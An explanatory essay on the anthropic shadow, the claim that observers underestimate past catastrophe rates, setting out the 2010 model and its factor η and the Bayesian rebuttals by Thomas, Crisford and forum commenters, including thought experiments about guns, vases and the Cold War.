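# The anthropic shadow and the estimation of catastrophe risk from the past

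## What the 2010 paper claimed

The anthropic shadow is the range of possible past catastrophes that nobody could find in their own history, because a catastrophe of that size at that time would have left nobody to find it. The term also refers to the claim that people who estimate the frequency of such catastrophes from their own past will get a figure that is too low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) introduced the term and argued for the claim in *Anthropic Shadow*. Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade; Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their article appeared in *Risk Analysis*, whose editors chose it as the best paper of the year, according to Bostrom's publication list, *Papers by Nick Bostrom*. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the paper's conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that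 unobservable histories exist but denies that they bias the estimates.

The hazards are mostly natural, such as asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and exploding stars near the Sun. They are so rare that written records hardly help, so geologists and astronomers look for traces of them in rock and ice. The researchers then divide the number of catastrophes found by the number of periods searched to get an observed frequency, F. Ćirković and his co-authors argued that for the worst catastrophes F is systematically lower than the true rate.

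Survivorship bias is the everyday version of the problem. Aircraft returning from combat have many holes in their wings and few in their engines, because most aircraft hit in the engine do not return. Anyone who took the returning aircraft for a fair sample would conclude that enemy fire seldom hits engines. Braverman (2018), in *The Athropic Shadow*, quotes an article from *The Atlantic* that applies the same reasoning to the Earth. The planet has craters a hundred miles across from the past billion years but none six hundred miles across, and an impact that large would have left nobody to observe the crater.

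Suppose 100 aircraft are hit, 50 in the engine and 50 elsewhere. All 50 of those hit elsewhere return, but only 5 of those hit in the engine do. The probability of an engine hit is 50 in 100, or 1/2, but among the 55 aircraft that return, the share with engine hits is 5 in 55, or 1/11. The 1/11 is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing (an engine hit) given another (the aircraft returned). Calculating it means excluding the lost aircraft and finding the share of engine hits among the rest.

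An air force can correct the error because it knows how many aircraft took off, but nobody on Earth has the corresponding list of planets. This kind of distortion is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because evidence reaches us only under conditions that let someone observe it. Ćirković and colleagues describe the anthropic shadow as a form of sampling bias, in which our record represents only events compatible with the existence of observers in the right place.

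### The single-catastrophe model

The paper's simplest model covers one stretch of past time in which one catastrophe may or may not have happened. The catastrophe rate, P, is the true chance that it happens. The survival probability, Q, is the chance that observers or their ancestors live through it. In the model, they are certain to survive if the catastrophe does not happen. The only evidence is that we exist today, and the problem is to find the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that evidence.

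Bayes's formula supplies the answer. For each hypothesis, multiply its prior probability (how probable it was before the evidence came in) by its likelihood (how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence). Then divide the product for the hypothesis of interest by the sum of the products for all of them. There are two hypotheses here:

- The catastrophe happened. The prior is P and the likelihood of our existing is Q, so the product is PQ.
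- It did not happen. The prior is 1 − P and the likelihood is 1, so the product is 1 − P.

Writing Pr for "the probability that" and a vertical bar for "given that", this yields

Pr(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The paper uses Toba as an example. This volcano on Sumatra erupted about 74,000 years ago, and one contested hypothesis holds that it may have reduced the human population to around 1,000 people. Suppose the probability of an eruption on that scale in a million years is P = 0.5, and the probability that humans survive it is Q = 0.1. Then PQ is 0.05, the denominator is 0.55, and the result is 1/11. As with the aircraft, the same result comes from counting survivors. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have the eruption, and observers survive on 50 of those. Observers also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or one in eleven,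 have an eruption in their geological record.

The trouble starts when the survivors make a forecast. Nothing about the volcano has changed, so the chance of an eruption in the next million years is still 1/2. Survivors who let their own past set their expectations will, according to the paper, put it at about 1/11. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom measure the gap with an overconfidence factor, η (the Greek letter eta), which is the true rate P divided by the probability that the catastrophe occurred given that we exist:

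η = P / Pr(catastrophe | we exist) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

For the Toba figures, η is 0.5 divided by 1/11, or 5.5. "Anthropic Shadow" interprets this as meaning that the real probability of the event is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate. A value of 1 would mean no bias, and the formula gives this value when survival is certain (Q = 1). When Q and P are both below 1, η is above 1, so survivors always underestimate the probability.

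Rewriting the formula as η = P + (1 − P)/Q makes its behaviour easier to see. These are some values:

| Survival probability Q | η if P = 0.5 | η if P = 0.1 | η if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 90.1 | 99.01 |
| 0.001 | 500.5 | 900.1 | 990.01 |

Within each row, the bias η is larger for rarer events, but for a given Q it never exceeds 1/Q. Down each column, η grows roughly tenfold each time survival becomes ten times less likely, and it grows without limit as Q approaches 0.

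When Q = 0, the survivors' record gives no information about the rate. The product PQ is then zero whatever the value of P, so survivors find no such catastrophe in their past whether its chance was one in a million or 99 in 100. The paper concludes that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. It grants that this may seem obvious but says that few people appreciate it. It accuses earlier physicists of overlooking the point when they argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived for so long.

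A real history offers many occasions for disaster, so the paper also sketches a version with n periods, in each of which a catastrophe may strike. In the notation used here, the probability that observers exist and find exactly k catastrophes behind them is

C(n, k) · P^k · (1 − P)^(n − k) · Q^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k catastrophes among n periods. The first three factors are the ordinary formula for k successes in n tries. The last one, Q^k, is there because the observers' line had to come through every one of the k disasters. Adding up over all values of k gives the total chance that anyone is left to look, (1 − P + PQ)^n. With the Toba figures and four periods this is 0.55 to the fourth power, about 9 per cent. On the few planets that make it, the average observed frequency F is again 1/11, against a true rate of 1/2.

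Ćirković and his two co-authors analysed the four-period case by assuming that every combination of rate and deadliness was equally probable before any evidence. A record with no catastrophes gives no information about how deadly they are. Each catastrophe in the record is evidence against extreme deadliness, because observers would be unlikely to survive several disasters that nearly always kill. As a next step, they proposed simulating a large number of worlds for each combination of rate and deadliness and seeing which ones survive their disasters. They wrote that it was already clear that the values among the survivors would be strongly biased.

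### Severity against time

The model uses a single probability of survival, regardless of when the catastrophe occurs. But the date matters, and the paper's best-known diagram includes it. The horizontal axis shows time, from the formation of the Earth to the present, and the vertical axis shows the severity of catastrophes. A boundary slopes down towards the present. Events below the boundary could have happened and still left us here. The shaded region above it, in the upper right, is the anthropic shadow, which contains events too severe and too recent for us to be here if they had happened.

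The boundary slopes because life needs time to recover. The impact at Chicxulub in Mexico, 65 million years ago, helped to end the dinosaurs and probably left the planet unfit to produce intelligent observers for some millions of years, but it did not stop them from appearing in the last million. The paper cites estimates that recovery from a mass extinction takes tens of millions of years. If life could recover from a catastrophe in 60 million years, we might find traces of one in old rocks but never in young ones. We could not find traces of a catastrophe that sterilised the planet for good, whatever its date. Ćirković (2008) wrote in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes* that however hard we search, we can never hope to find traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid that struck the Earth within the last million years, though such an impact still has some probability of happening in the future.

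Because of the sloping boundary, the record will seem to show the world growing safer even if the danger has stayed the same. *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that the largest disaster we could see gets smaller as we approach the present. The 2010 paper claims to find a pattern of this kind in a plot of known impact craters by age and size, where the corner for large, recent craters is empty.

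Ćirković and colleagues distinguish two distributions. One is the distribution in nature, such as how many asteroids of each size cross the Earth's orbit or how many volcanic hot spots can produce a giant eruption. The other is the empirical distribution that geologists assemble from craters, ash layers and the collapsed remains of volcanoes. Forecasts need the first, which scientists usually infer from the second after correcting for ordinary losses such as the erosion of old craters. Ćirković and colleagues argue that another correction is needed, because even a perfectly preserved record would contain no events in the shaded region. If scientists simply extend the empirical curve into that region, they will underestimate the chance of the largest events.

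### Where the authors expected the bias

The paper does not claim that every estimate of disaster suffers in this way. It expects the bias where a hazard meets three conditions:

- The hazard could have destroyed our species or its predecessors.
- Its rate is sufficiently uncertain.
- Estimates of its frequency rest largely on terrestrial records.

Asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extremely strong solar flares are all subject to the anthropic shadow to some degree. Supervolcanoes are the clearest case, since the evidence for them lies in the Earth's crust and Toba may have come close to wiping out humanity. The case for stellar explosions is weaker, because astronomers can also observe them in other galaxies, where their occurrence doesn't depend on whether anyone survived here.

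Outside knowledge can remove the bias, as the example of a collision with a black hole shows. If people knew nothing of astronomy, a complete history of the Earth would not let them estimate the chance of such a collision tomorrow, since they could only find that it had not happened yet. But astronomers know roughly which stars surround the Sun and how stellar masses are distributed, and none of that knowledge comes from the Earth's survival. According to the paper, the resulting estimate is practically free of the bias. The argument does not apply to most human-made dangers, such as nuclear wars or laboratory accidents, because deep history contains hardly any statistics about them that could mislead anyone.

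### Earlier statements and later uses of the name

The core of the argument was in print before 2010. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers always find themselves in places that have escaped them. The single-catastrophe model, including the factor η, the coin-toss eruption and the figure of 5.5, comes from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

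Ćirković was instead responding at the time to supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that complex life is very uncommon in the galaxy. They had argued that Earth had enough catastrophe to clear out old species and make room for new ones, but too little to end life or keep it microbial. The Chicxulub impact fits this pattern. The body that struck there was 10 to 20 kilometres across, and Ćirković agreed that humans would not exist today if it had been much smaller or much larger. But he denied that this shows Earth is special. Any observers will find that their planet's history allowed them to exist, so Earth's record cannot show whether catastrophes do more or less damage on other planets.

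The model showed how badly the local record might mislead, and Ćirković traced the error to an asymmetry between past and future. A great catastrophe may happen tomorrow, but even without knowing any geology, we cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented us from being here to look. The 2010 paper turned this reasoning about life in the galaxy into a warning for people who estimate risks.

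Some writers now also use "anthropic shadow" for arguments about the present, such as reading lucky accidents as signs of hidden danger. After a malfunction at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how many failures it would take to count as such a sign. One reader, starting from odds of a billion to one against the machine being able to destroy the world, arrived at thirteen. Others apply the term to the future. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, akarlin (2025) suggested that a war over Taiwan or an act of bioterrorism might set back dangerous AI and so save us. One commenter replied that this was belief in magic under a new name, and another that a five-year delay would be far too short for the argument to work. Miller and Turchin take the forward-looking idea seriously but consider the name misapplied,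 since it originally meant the underestimation of past risks. They propose "future anthropic shadow" instead.

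## The probability argument that the bias cancels

Toby Crisford, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the 2010 paper's reasoning to an imaginary planet where the catastrophe never kills anyone. It strikes at random, at a rate the inhabitants do not know, and each strike has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue.

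The inhabitants could now argue that the number of catastrophes in their past gives too low an estimate of the rate, because their sky is blue and, at any given rate, planets that still have a blue sky have had fewer catastrophes than average. This is almost exactly the argument for the anthropic shadow. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. The rate affects the colour of the sky only by affecting how many catastrophes there are. Once the inhabitants have counted the catastrophes in their rocks, they learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky.

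### How the survival probability drops out

The 2010 paper's formula for n periods fits this planet too, if Q now stands for the chance that the sky stays blue after a catastrophe. The probability of k catastrophes with the sky still blue at the end is

C(n, k) · P^k · (1 − P)^(n − k) · Q^k.

To estimate P, the inhabitants hold the record fixed and compare how probable different values of P make it. Neither C(n, k) nor Q^k contains P, so they multiply the likelihood of every candidate rate by the same number and don't affect which rate fits best. That leaves P^k (1 − P)^(n − k), which is also the likelihood for a bent coin that lands heads k times in n tosses. Its logarithm is k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P). Setting the slope of the logarithm to zero gives k/P = (n − k)/(1 − P), or P = k/n. The rate that best fits the evidence is therefore the observed frequency F, whatever the value of Q.

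The likelihood peak gets sharper as the record gets longer. With 8 catastrophes in 20 periods, a rate of 0.5 has about two-thirds of the likelihood of 0.4. With 160 in 400, the frequency is the same, but a rate of 0.5 has about 1/3,000 of the likelihood of 0.4.

The inhabitants may still take the blue sky into account if they wish, but then they have to count everything it implies. The same probability splits into two parts:

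Pr(k catastrophes and survival | P) = Pr(survival | P) × Pr(k catastrophes | survival, P).

Survival is more probable when catastrophes are rare, so surviving is evidence of a low rate. But survivors tend to find few catastrophes in their past even when the rate is high, so a record of k catastrophes in n periods suggests a rate above k/n. People who argue for the anthropic shadow account for the second effect but leave out the evidence from survival.

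The Toba figures show the size of both effects. Suppose that survivors find one catastrophe in 11 periods and know that Q is 0.1. They want to compare a rate of 1/11, which matches their record, with the rate of 1/2 that the factor of 5.5 would suggest. (This example is an illustration and comes from none of the works discussed.)

| | If P = 1/11 | If P = 1/2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 39.1% | 0.139% | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
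| One catastrophe, given survival | 9.86% | 38.6% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.86% | 0.0537% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72. Comparing P(1 − P)^10 for the two rates, without correcting for the anthropic shadow, also gives 72. If the two rates were initially equally probable, the survivors should now be almost 99 per cent confident that the rate is 1/11.

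The 2010 paper contains the same result but does not state it. If all combinations of rate and deadliness are equally probable beforehand, as Ćirković and colleagues assumed, Bayes's formula makes the probability of each combination proportional to P^k (1 − P)^(n − k) multiplied by Q^k. The paper prints the constant in front upside down, but this does not affect the shape of the distribution. Because the rate and the deadliness appear in separate factors, the probabilities of the possible rates are the same as for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses. The most probable rate is k/n, and the average over all the possible rates is (k + 1)/(n + 2). In the case the paper plots, two disasters in four periods, both figures are 1/2.

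This also shows that survivors don't need to know Q for the bias to cancel, but they do need to treat the rate and deadliness of catastrophes as independent beforehand. Someone who already believed that frequent catastrophes are usually mild would take surviving several as a sign that catastrophes are mild, and therefore more frequent. But the inhabitants under the blue sky, who were never in danger, would have the same reason to adjust their estimate.

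### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

Crisford's people could have looked up and seen green, but nobody could have found the Earth lifeless. Thomas tries to show that this difference between the planets does not matter, using a series of examples that changes in small steps from a coin to a deadly volcano.

The argument starts with Jacob, who tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. He should end up confident that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he observed. In the next version, Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who may bark whenever she sees heads, but she never barks. Her silence makes it likely that there were few heads, but Jacob has counted the heads, so he can ignore her silence. Gemma has the same role as the sky on Crisford's planet.

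Jack, at the other end, is the nth in a line of Earthlings, one per generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives an eruption with probability Q. Jack knows Q and works out the frequency of eruptions from the rocks. Thomas places Jill between Jack and Jacob. She lives at the same time as Jack but on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She learns all about the Earth, including how many eruptions it has had and that none of them ended life.

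Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and she could have found it dead. If the anthropic shadow distorts Jack's estimate, he and Jill ought to reach different estimates. But they can share nearly all their evidence. Both know how the eruptions work, the value of Q, the whole history of both planets, and that Jack and Jill exist. The only difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas cannot see how either fact could bear on the rate of eruptions. Whatever the rate, someone with the shared evidence must be either Jack or Jill, and it is natural to treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

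Thomas rejects the objection that Jack, unlike Jill, can be sure without investigation that no eruption was fatal. On his view, both infer this from the way the eruptions work and from the fact that there is an nth Earthling. Jack had to learn that he is that Earthling, since for all he could tell in advance he might have been Jill. This part of the argument is hard to resist, because Jill can count the Earth's long survival as evidence that it is safe, and an Earthling who refused to do so would be ignoring something they both know.

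The step from the dog to Mars is more open to dispute. A fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people ever live, and on some theories of self-locating belief (belief about who and where one is) that number affects the probabilities. Thomas prefers a simpler principle: if you know the chance of an event, your confidence in it should, in normal circumstances, equal that chance. He thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins depended on how many people a toss might eventually bring into existence, though he expects readers to disagree.

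### What the factor of 5.5 measures

Thomas agrees with the arithmetic that gives η = 5.5 for Toba (1/2 divided by 1/11) but finds it hard to tell what the number means in the 2010 paper. He works out two questions that it might be an answer to.

Suppose Jack knows there were no fatal eruptions but has not yet examined the rocks, and somebody tells him that P is 1/2. He should expect the rocks to show a frequency below 1/2, because a history with few eruptions is more likely to have had no fatal one. If Q is 0.1, he should expect about 1/11. The factor of 5.5 therefore describes how far his record will probably fall below a rate he already knows.

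Anyone estimating risk has the opposite problem, since they know the frequency and want the rate. For Jack in that position there is another formula. Given that nothing fatal happened, the rate that makes an observed frequency F most probable is

F / (Q + (1 − Q)F).

If F is 1/11 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/2. So learning the frequency is strong evidence for a rate 5.5 times higher, provided Jack already knows that nothing fatal happened. But by then he should already be confident that the rate is close to zero, because life has survived for so many generations. Learning the frequency raises his estimate from there to about 1/11. A longer record makes the frequency stronger evidence for 1/2, but it also makes life's survival stronger evidence for a low rate. Overall, it makes Jack more confident in the frequency he observed. If he looked at the rocks first instead, he would estimate about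 1/11, and learning afterwards that no eruption was fatal would not change his estimate.

Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect, which means drawing a conclusion from new evidence while ignoring how probable the conclusion was before. Medical tests are the usual example. Suppose a test comes back negative for everyone who is healthy and for only 1 per cent of people who have the disease. Jones belongs to a group of 10,000 people, of whom 9,990 have the disease. If they all take the test, about 100 of those with the disease will test negative, along with the 10 who are healthy. If Jones tests negative, he is therefore still about 91 per cent likely to be ill, and he would be neglecting the base rate if he concluded that he was almost certainly well. His result is strong evidence of health, just as the frequency of 1/11 is strong evidence for a rate of 1/2, but in both cases the earlier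 evidence against that conclusion was stronger.

### When every catastrophe is fatal

If Q is zero, survivors always find an empty record, which is why the 2010 paper concluded that estimates drawn from it deserve no confidence. Jack can still learn a good deal about P from being the nth Earthling, because the probability that life lasts that long is (1 − P)^n, which is highest when P is zero and falls quickly as P rises. If P were 0.3 per cent, life would last 1,000 generations only about one time in twenty. Once Jack knows he is the nth Earthling, he can learn nothing more from the rocks, because he already knows they contain no eruptions.

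Thomas compares this with a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The tosses are evidence that the chance of heads is close to zero, but not that it is exactly zero. An estimate of zero is probably too low, because a chance can't be lower than zero, and this is true whether or not heads would kill you. In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter named Trammell made the same point about rain. In a place where it has never rained, the past frequency is zero but the real chance is probably a little higher, so it makes sense to start with some estimate and lower it as the dry spell continues.

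The idea that an empty record is worthless comes partly from familiar examples of bad sampling, and Thomas examines two. Sarah fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch gives her little reason to think the pond has no small fish. David finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has ever had a fatal heart attack, but he learns almost nothing about the diet from this.

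Small changes to the stories reverse both verdicts. If Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in this particular pond, then the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. If David picked his ten people at random when they were young, and all of them reached 100, their survival is evidence for the diet. The verdict depends on whether the fact that limits the sample is connected with the thing one wants to know. In the original story, David went looking for centenarians and would have found some on almost any diet. At least as Thomas sets up the case, nobody chose the Earth from a list of planets because it had survived, so its survival counts as evidence.

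How much a record without catastrophes counts as evidence depends on the number of periods it covers. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, considers someone who, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent a year (a 4 per cent chance of another such crisis times a 25 per cent chance that it escalates). The chance of then going 62 years without a war is about 54 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and about 94 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. The quiet years therefore favour the lower figure by less than 2 to 1. How deadly the war would have been doesn't affect this ratio, because with no catastrophes in the record Q^k equals 1.

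### Too low on average, yet right not to correct

The result still sounds paradoxical, since survivors as a group do find too few catastrophes in their past. Crisford (2019), *What is the reasoning behind the anthropic shadow effect*, described this problem three years before the blue-sky planet example. In Crisford's example, a coin is tossed 100 times, and a second coin is tossed after every head. If both coins ever land heads, someone permanently paints a blue marker red. Over many simulations with the first coin's bias held fixed, the runs that end with a blue marker will on average have a lower frequency of heads than the coin's true chance of heads. But a person who has seen 100 tosses and a blue marker should estimate that chance from the number of heads they saw.

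Counting planets shows how both can be true. If the catastrophe rate is 1/11 on 100,000 planets and 1/2 on another 100,000, and Q stays at 0.1, life survives 11 periods on about 39,100 of the safer planets and 139 of the dangerous ones. Survivors find an average catastrophe frequency of 1/101 on the safer planets, where the true rate is 1/11, and 1/11 on the dangerous ones, where it is 1/2. At either rate, the average survivor's record shows too few catastrophes, as the 2010 paper says.

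But survivors don't know which kind of planet they live on. They know only their own record, so they should consider all the planets with that record. About 38,550 of the safer planets and 537 of the dangerous ones had exactly one catastrophe. These catastrophes killed everyone on nine-tenths of the planets in each group, leaving survivors on about 3,855 safer planets and 54 dangerous ones. The odds of being on a safer planet therefore remain 72 to 1, as they were before the extinctions. If all these survivors multiplied their observed frequency by 5.5, they would correct the estimate on the 54 dangerous planets but replace a correct estimate with a wrong one on the 3,855 safer planets.

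Will Howard, another commenter on Thomas's paper, at first thought that decisions would bring the bias back. In Howard's game, a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and a red ball means extinction. After many draws, the game master offers a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent risk of extinction. Suppose 20 per cent of the balls are red. If the earlier draws could have killed the player, anyone who reaches the choice has never seen a red ball, so they will think the jar is safe and choose another draw, which is the worse option. A player whose earlier draws were only for practice will have seen plenty of red balls and will correctly choose the fixed risk. Howard concluded that the player whose earlier draws could have been fatal should stay closer to the original estimate of the danger.

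Lukas Finnveden asked how two players with the same beliefs and aims could have reason to choose differently. Howard then wrote a simulation, found that ordinary Bayesian updating was also the best strategy for the player at risk, and withdrew the objection. Players with jars that are 20 per cent red do choose wrongly, but few of them live to make the choice, and most survivors have a safer jar. Howard's example still shows how much depends on the starting estimate. A long run of luck can support a very low rate only if one had not almost ruled that rate out beforehand. It is hard to imagine how anyone could weight a coin to land heads 99 per cent of the time, so after 30 heads in a row it would still be foolish to stake one's life on the next toss.

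### Reception

Thomas's institute, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, released the working paper in September 2024, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom do not appear to have published a reply. Bostrom's *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle* still summarises their 2010 article with the warning that we risk underestimating catastrophes that lie in the shadow. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, last edited in 2022, also treats the bias as real and credits Ćirković and colleagues with a model for correcting it.

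Most of the published reaction to Thomas's paper is in its forum thread, and most of it is favourable. Eli Rose, who posted the link, was more than 80 per cent confident of eventually agreeing with all of the paper, and said that people in effective altruism often took the anthropic shadow for granted in conversation. Trammell found the argument definitive. Owen Cotton-Barratt had long been suspicious of the anthropic shadow and credited Thomas with the first account to explain why both sides seemed to have good arguments. Oliver Habryka preferred two earlier forum critiques, including Crisford's, because their assumptions about anthropic reasoning were explicit.

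The blogger Scott Alexander doubted the argument and asked why we can't explain our luck in avoiding catastrophes the way we explain our luck in living on a habitable planet. Most planets cannot support life, but we could not have found ourselves on one of those. Trammell answered that the two cases are alike. He said our survival is evidence that this planet is hospitable, both in its atmosphere and in the rarity of its supervolcanoes, but not that other planets are.

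Trammell also gave a small example in which the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability, and the world lasts two years at most. Anyone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 1/2 to 5/14, and both main theories of anthropic reasoning give that figure. Finnveden pointed out that the theories give different figures if there is a second inhabited planet. Alexander thought that the paper had refuted the simple argument for the anthropic shadow, but that a version of it might still hold if there are many planets and one makes strange assumptions about which observers to count.

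## Thought experiments on survival and many worlds

The bias cancels only if survival counts as evidence. The best reason to deny this is that nobody can observe their own non-existence. Survivors were bound to find that they had survived, so perhaps they should take their survival as given and learn nothing from it. Thomas quotes a bold version of this argument from Tegmark and Bostrom. They wrote that if observers need at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long does not even let us reject, with 99 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that something sterilises the average cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years.

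In the split likelihood, this defence sets the probability of survival to 1 for every catastrophe rate. That leaves only the factor that makes a sparse record compatible with a high rate, so the anthropic shadow returns in full.

### Two guns and a poisoned cake

Crisford tested the defence with a version of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival carries no information, the player is still equally likely to be holding either gun, whereas ordinary updating gives a 99.9 per cent probability that it is the safer one.

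Now the player must fire again, with either gun. A player who has learned nothing from surviving the first round should have no preference, but an outsider betting on the game would care which gun the player chose. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, since survival depends almost entirely on the first pick. A player who plans to switch is certain to fire the dangerous gun once, and survives both rounds about 0.1 per cent of the time. Crisford also imagined two planets in our solar system, one with far more catastrophes than the other. People who refused to learn from their quiet past might move to the more dangerous planet.

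Jonas Moss, who commented on Crisford's post, was at first unpersuaded. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which includes both dead and living worlds, from the worm's-eye view of somebody inside a living world, and argued that anyone with the worm's-eye view must condition on being alive. Moss thought intuitions about guns proved little because intuition is a poor guide to probability. Moss compared the situation to someone outside the universe promising to show you a world with a blue sky, then drawing worlds until one turns up. You were going to see a blue sky in any case, so you should condition on it. Crisford replied that this might be a fair model if many worlds exist, but that if there is only one, nothing guarantees that anyone will be there to see it.

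The betting argument changed Moss's mind. A worm who treats the blue sky as certain cannot reason about whether it might turn green tomorrow. The player with the guns would ignore the possibility of death when learning but consider it when choosing, which Moss called incoherent. Moss later disowned the original argument but remained uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

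The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) describes a similar case in which someone must eat one wild mushroom a day until rescue comes. Half the species kill 99 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent, and nobody can tell which are which. If survival were no evidence about a species, picking a new one at random every day would be as sensible as sticking with the first one that did no harm. Over ten days, however, picking at random gives a survival chance of about 0.1 per cent, while sticking with the first harmless one gives about 45 per cent.

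Pruss had earlier asked which rule for updating beliefs a person should adopt before a dangerous experiment. The person can follow the rule only if they survive and remain rational. In other outcomes the choice of rule makes no difference, so those outcomes give no reason to depart from the ordinary rule. Pruss concluded that survivorship bias does not arise in the first person, at least in cases like this.

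*Non-poisonous cake* isolates the role of death more clearly. A coin is equally likely to be fair, to land heads three times in four, or to land tails three times in four. You toss it, cover it, eat some cake, and then look. It landed tails, so the probability of tails on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 7/12. Then you learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have been poisoned. It is hard to see why this should return your estimate to 1/2. You can rule out both the history in which you saw heads and the one in which heads killed you. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* treats these as equivalent, since neither history contains the person now reasoning.

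Crisford found another drawback to the defence. The constants of physics seem finely tuned for life, and many people take this as evidence that there are many universes with different constants. If our existence never gave us information, it could not support that conclusion either. Moss thought the two problems might differ enough to need separate treatment.

### The vase game

A more modest defence is that survivors learn something but can never use it. A contributor to LessWrong argued for this with a game in which nobody dies. The player aims a six-chamber revolver at an antique vase worth V. The revolver holds n bullets, from one to five, and the player does not know n. The player spins the drum before every shot and earns a reward R each time the chamber is empty. A bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. The player can stop at any point before that and take the vase.

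If the player knew n, the only sensible strategies would be to stop at once or to keep firing, because every shot carries the same risk. Continuing to fire earns R(6 − n)/n on average, which is more than V when n is below 6R/(R + V). But players who are still in the game have seen only empty chambers, whatever n is. The contributor concluded that they can learn nothing useful. Anyone willing to fire the first shot will be willing to fire the next, and will discover that this was a mistake only when a bullet breaks the vase.

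A commenter replied that this overlooks players who have no choice. As an illustration that does not come from the exchange, suppose the five values of n are equally probable and the vase is worth 2R. Continuing to play is worth 1.74R on average, so a player who is free to choose takes the vase. If someone forces the player to fire once and the chamber is empty, guns with few bullets become more probable. Continuing is then worth 2.48R, and the player should leave the vase. The game's inventor conceded the point. Natural catastrophes resemble the forced version, since our ancestors did not choose to live near supervolcanoes.

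In a second version of the game, three of the six chambers are always loaded, with ammunition from a bag that contains an unknown share of blanks. A blank goes off harmlessly and counts as a near miss. The inventor estimated the share of blanks by conditioning on still being in play, and took a long run without near misses as a bad sign. After 20 empty chambers in a row, this method favours a bag with no blanks over a bag of only blanks by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. But no round from the bag has gone off, and 20 empty chambers are equally improbable whatever the bag contains, so they are no evidence about its contents.

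The inventor defended the method by arguing that its estimates converge on the true share of blanks. They do for players who last long enough, but the method does not account for the fact that far fewer players last that long with dangerous bags than with harmless ones.

### The Cold War under two theories

Each of these games has one player, but a catastrophe for humanity also changes how many people ever live. Philosophers disagree about how that number should affect one's beliefs. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the members of a set of observers, called your reference class, who exist in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence for worlds with more observers.

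The doomsday argument shows how SSA and SIA differ. Suppose that the human race will number either a billion or a trillion people, with equal probability, and you learn that you are the 45,639,104th. SSA treats you as a random draw from all of these people, so your number is 1,000 times more likely if the total is a billion, and you should expect the human race to end early, at odds of 1,000 to 1. Under SIA, your existence favoured the larger total by 1,000 to 1 before you learned your number, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even. Both theories have uncomfortable implications, because SSA lets people predict extinction from their birth rank and SIA makes them confident, without any observation, that the universe is heavily populated.

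Jessica Taylor, in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, applied both theories to the Cold War. Taylor had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow when there is only one inhabited world, but calculated that it does not. In the example, a Cold War either happens or doesn't, and the world is either prone to nuclear war or fairly stable. The four combinations are equally probable. If the Cold War happens, it causes extinction 99 per cent of the time in the war-prone world and 10 per cent in the stable one. A billion people live before the Cold War and, unless humanity dies out, another billion live after it.

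You find yourself living after the Cold War. That leaves two possibilities:

- The world is war-prone and survived, with a prior probability of 1/4 × 1%, or 0.25%.
- The world is stable and survived, with a prior probability of 1/4 × 90%, or 22.5%.

In both cases half of all the people who ever live are born into the period after the Cold War, so drawing an observer at random does not change the ratio. The odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the stable world, and the probability that the risk was high falls from 50 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Under SIA, the probability of high risk is 43.6 per cent before you know when you live, because war-prone worlds have fewer people on average. Once you know, it also falls to 1.1 per cent. The two results match because both of the remaining worlds contain two billion people.

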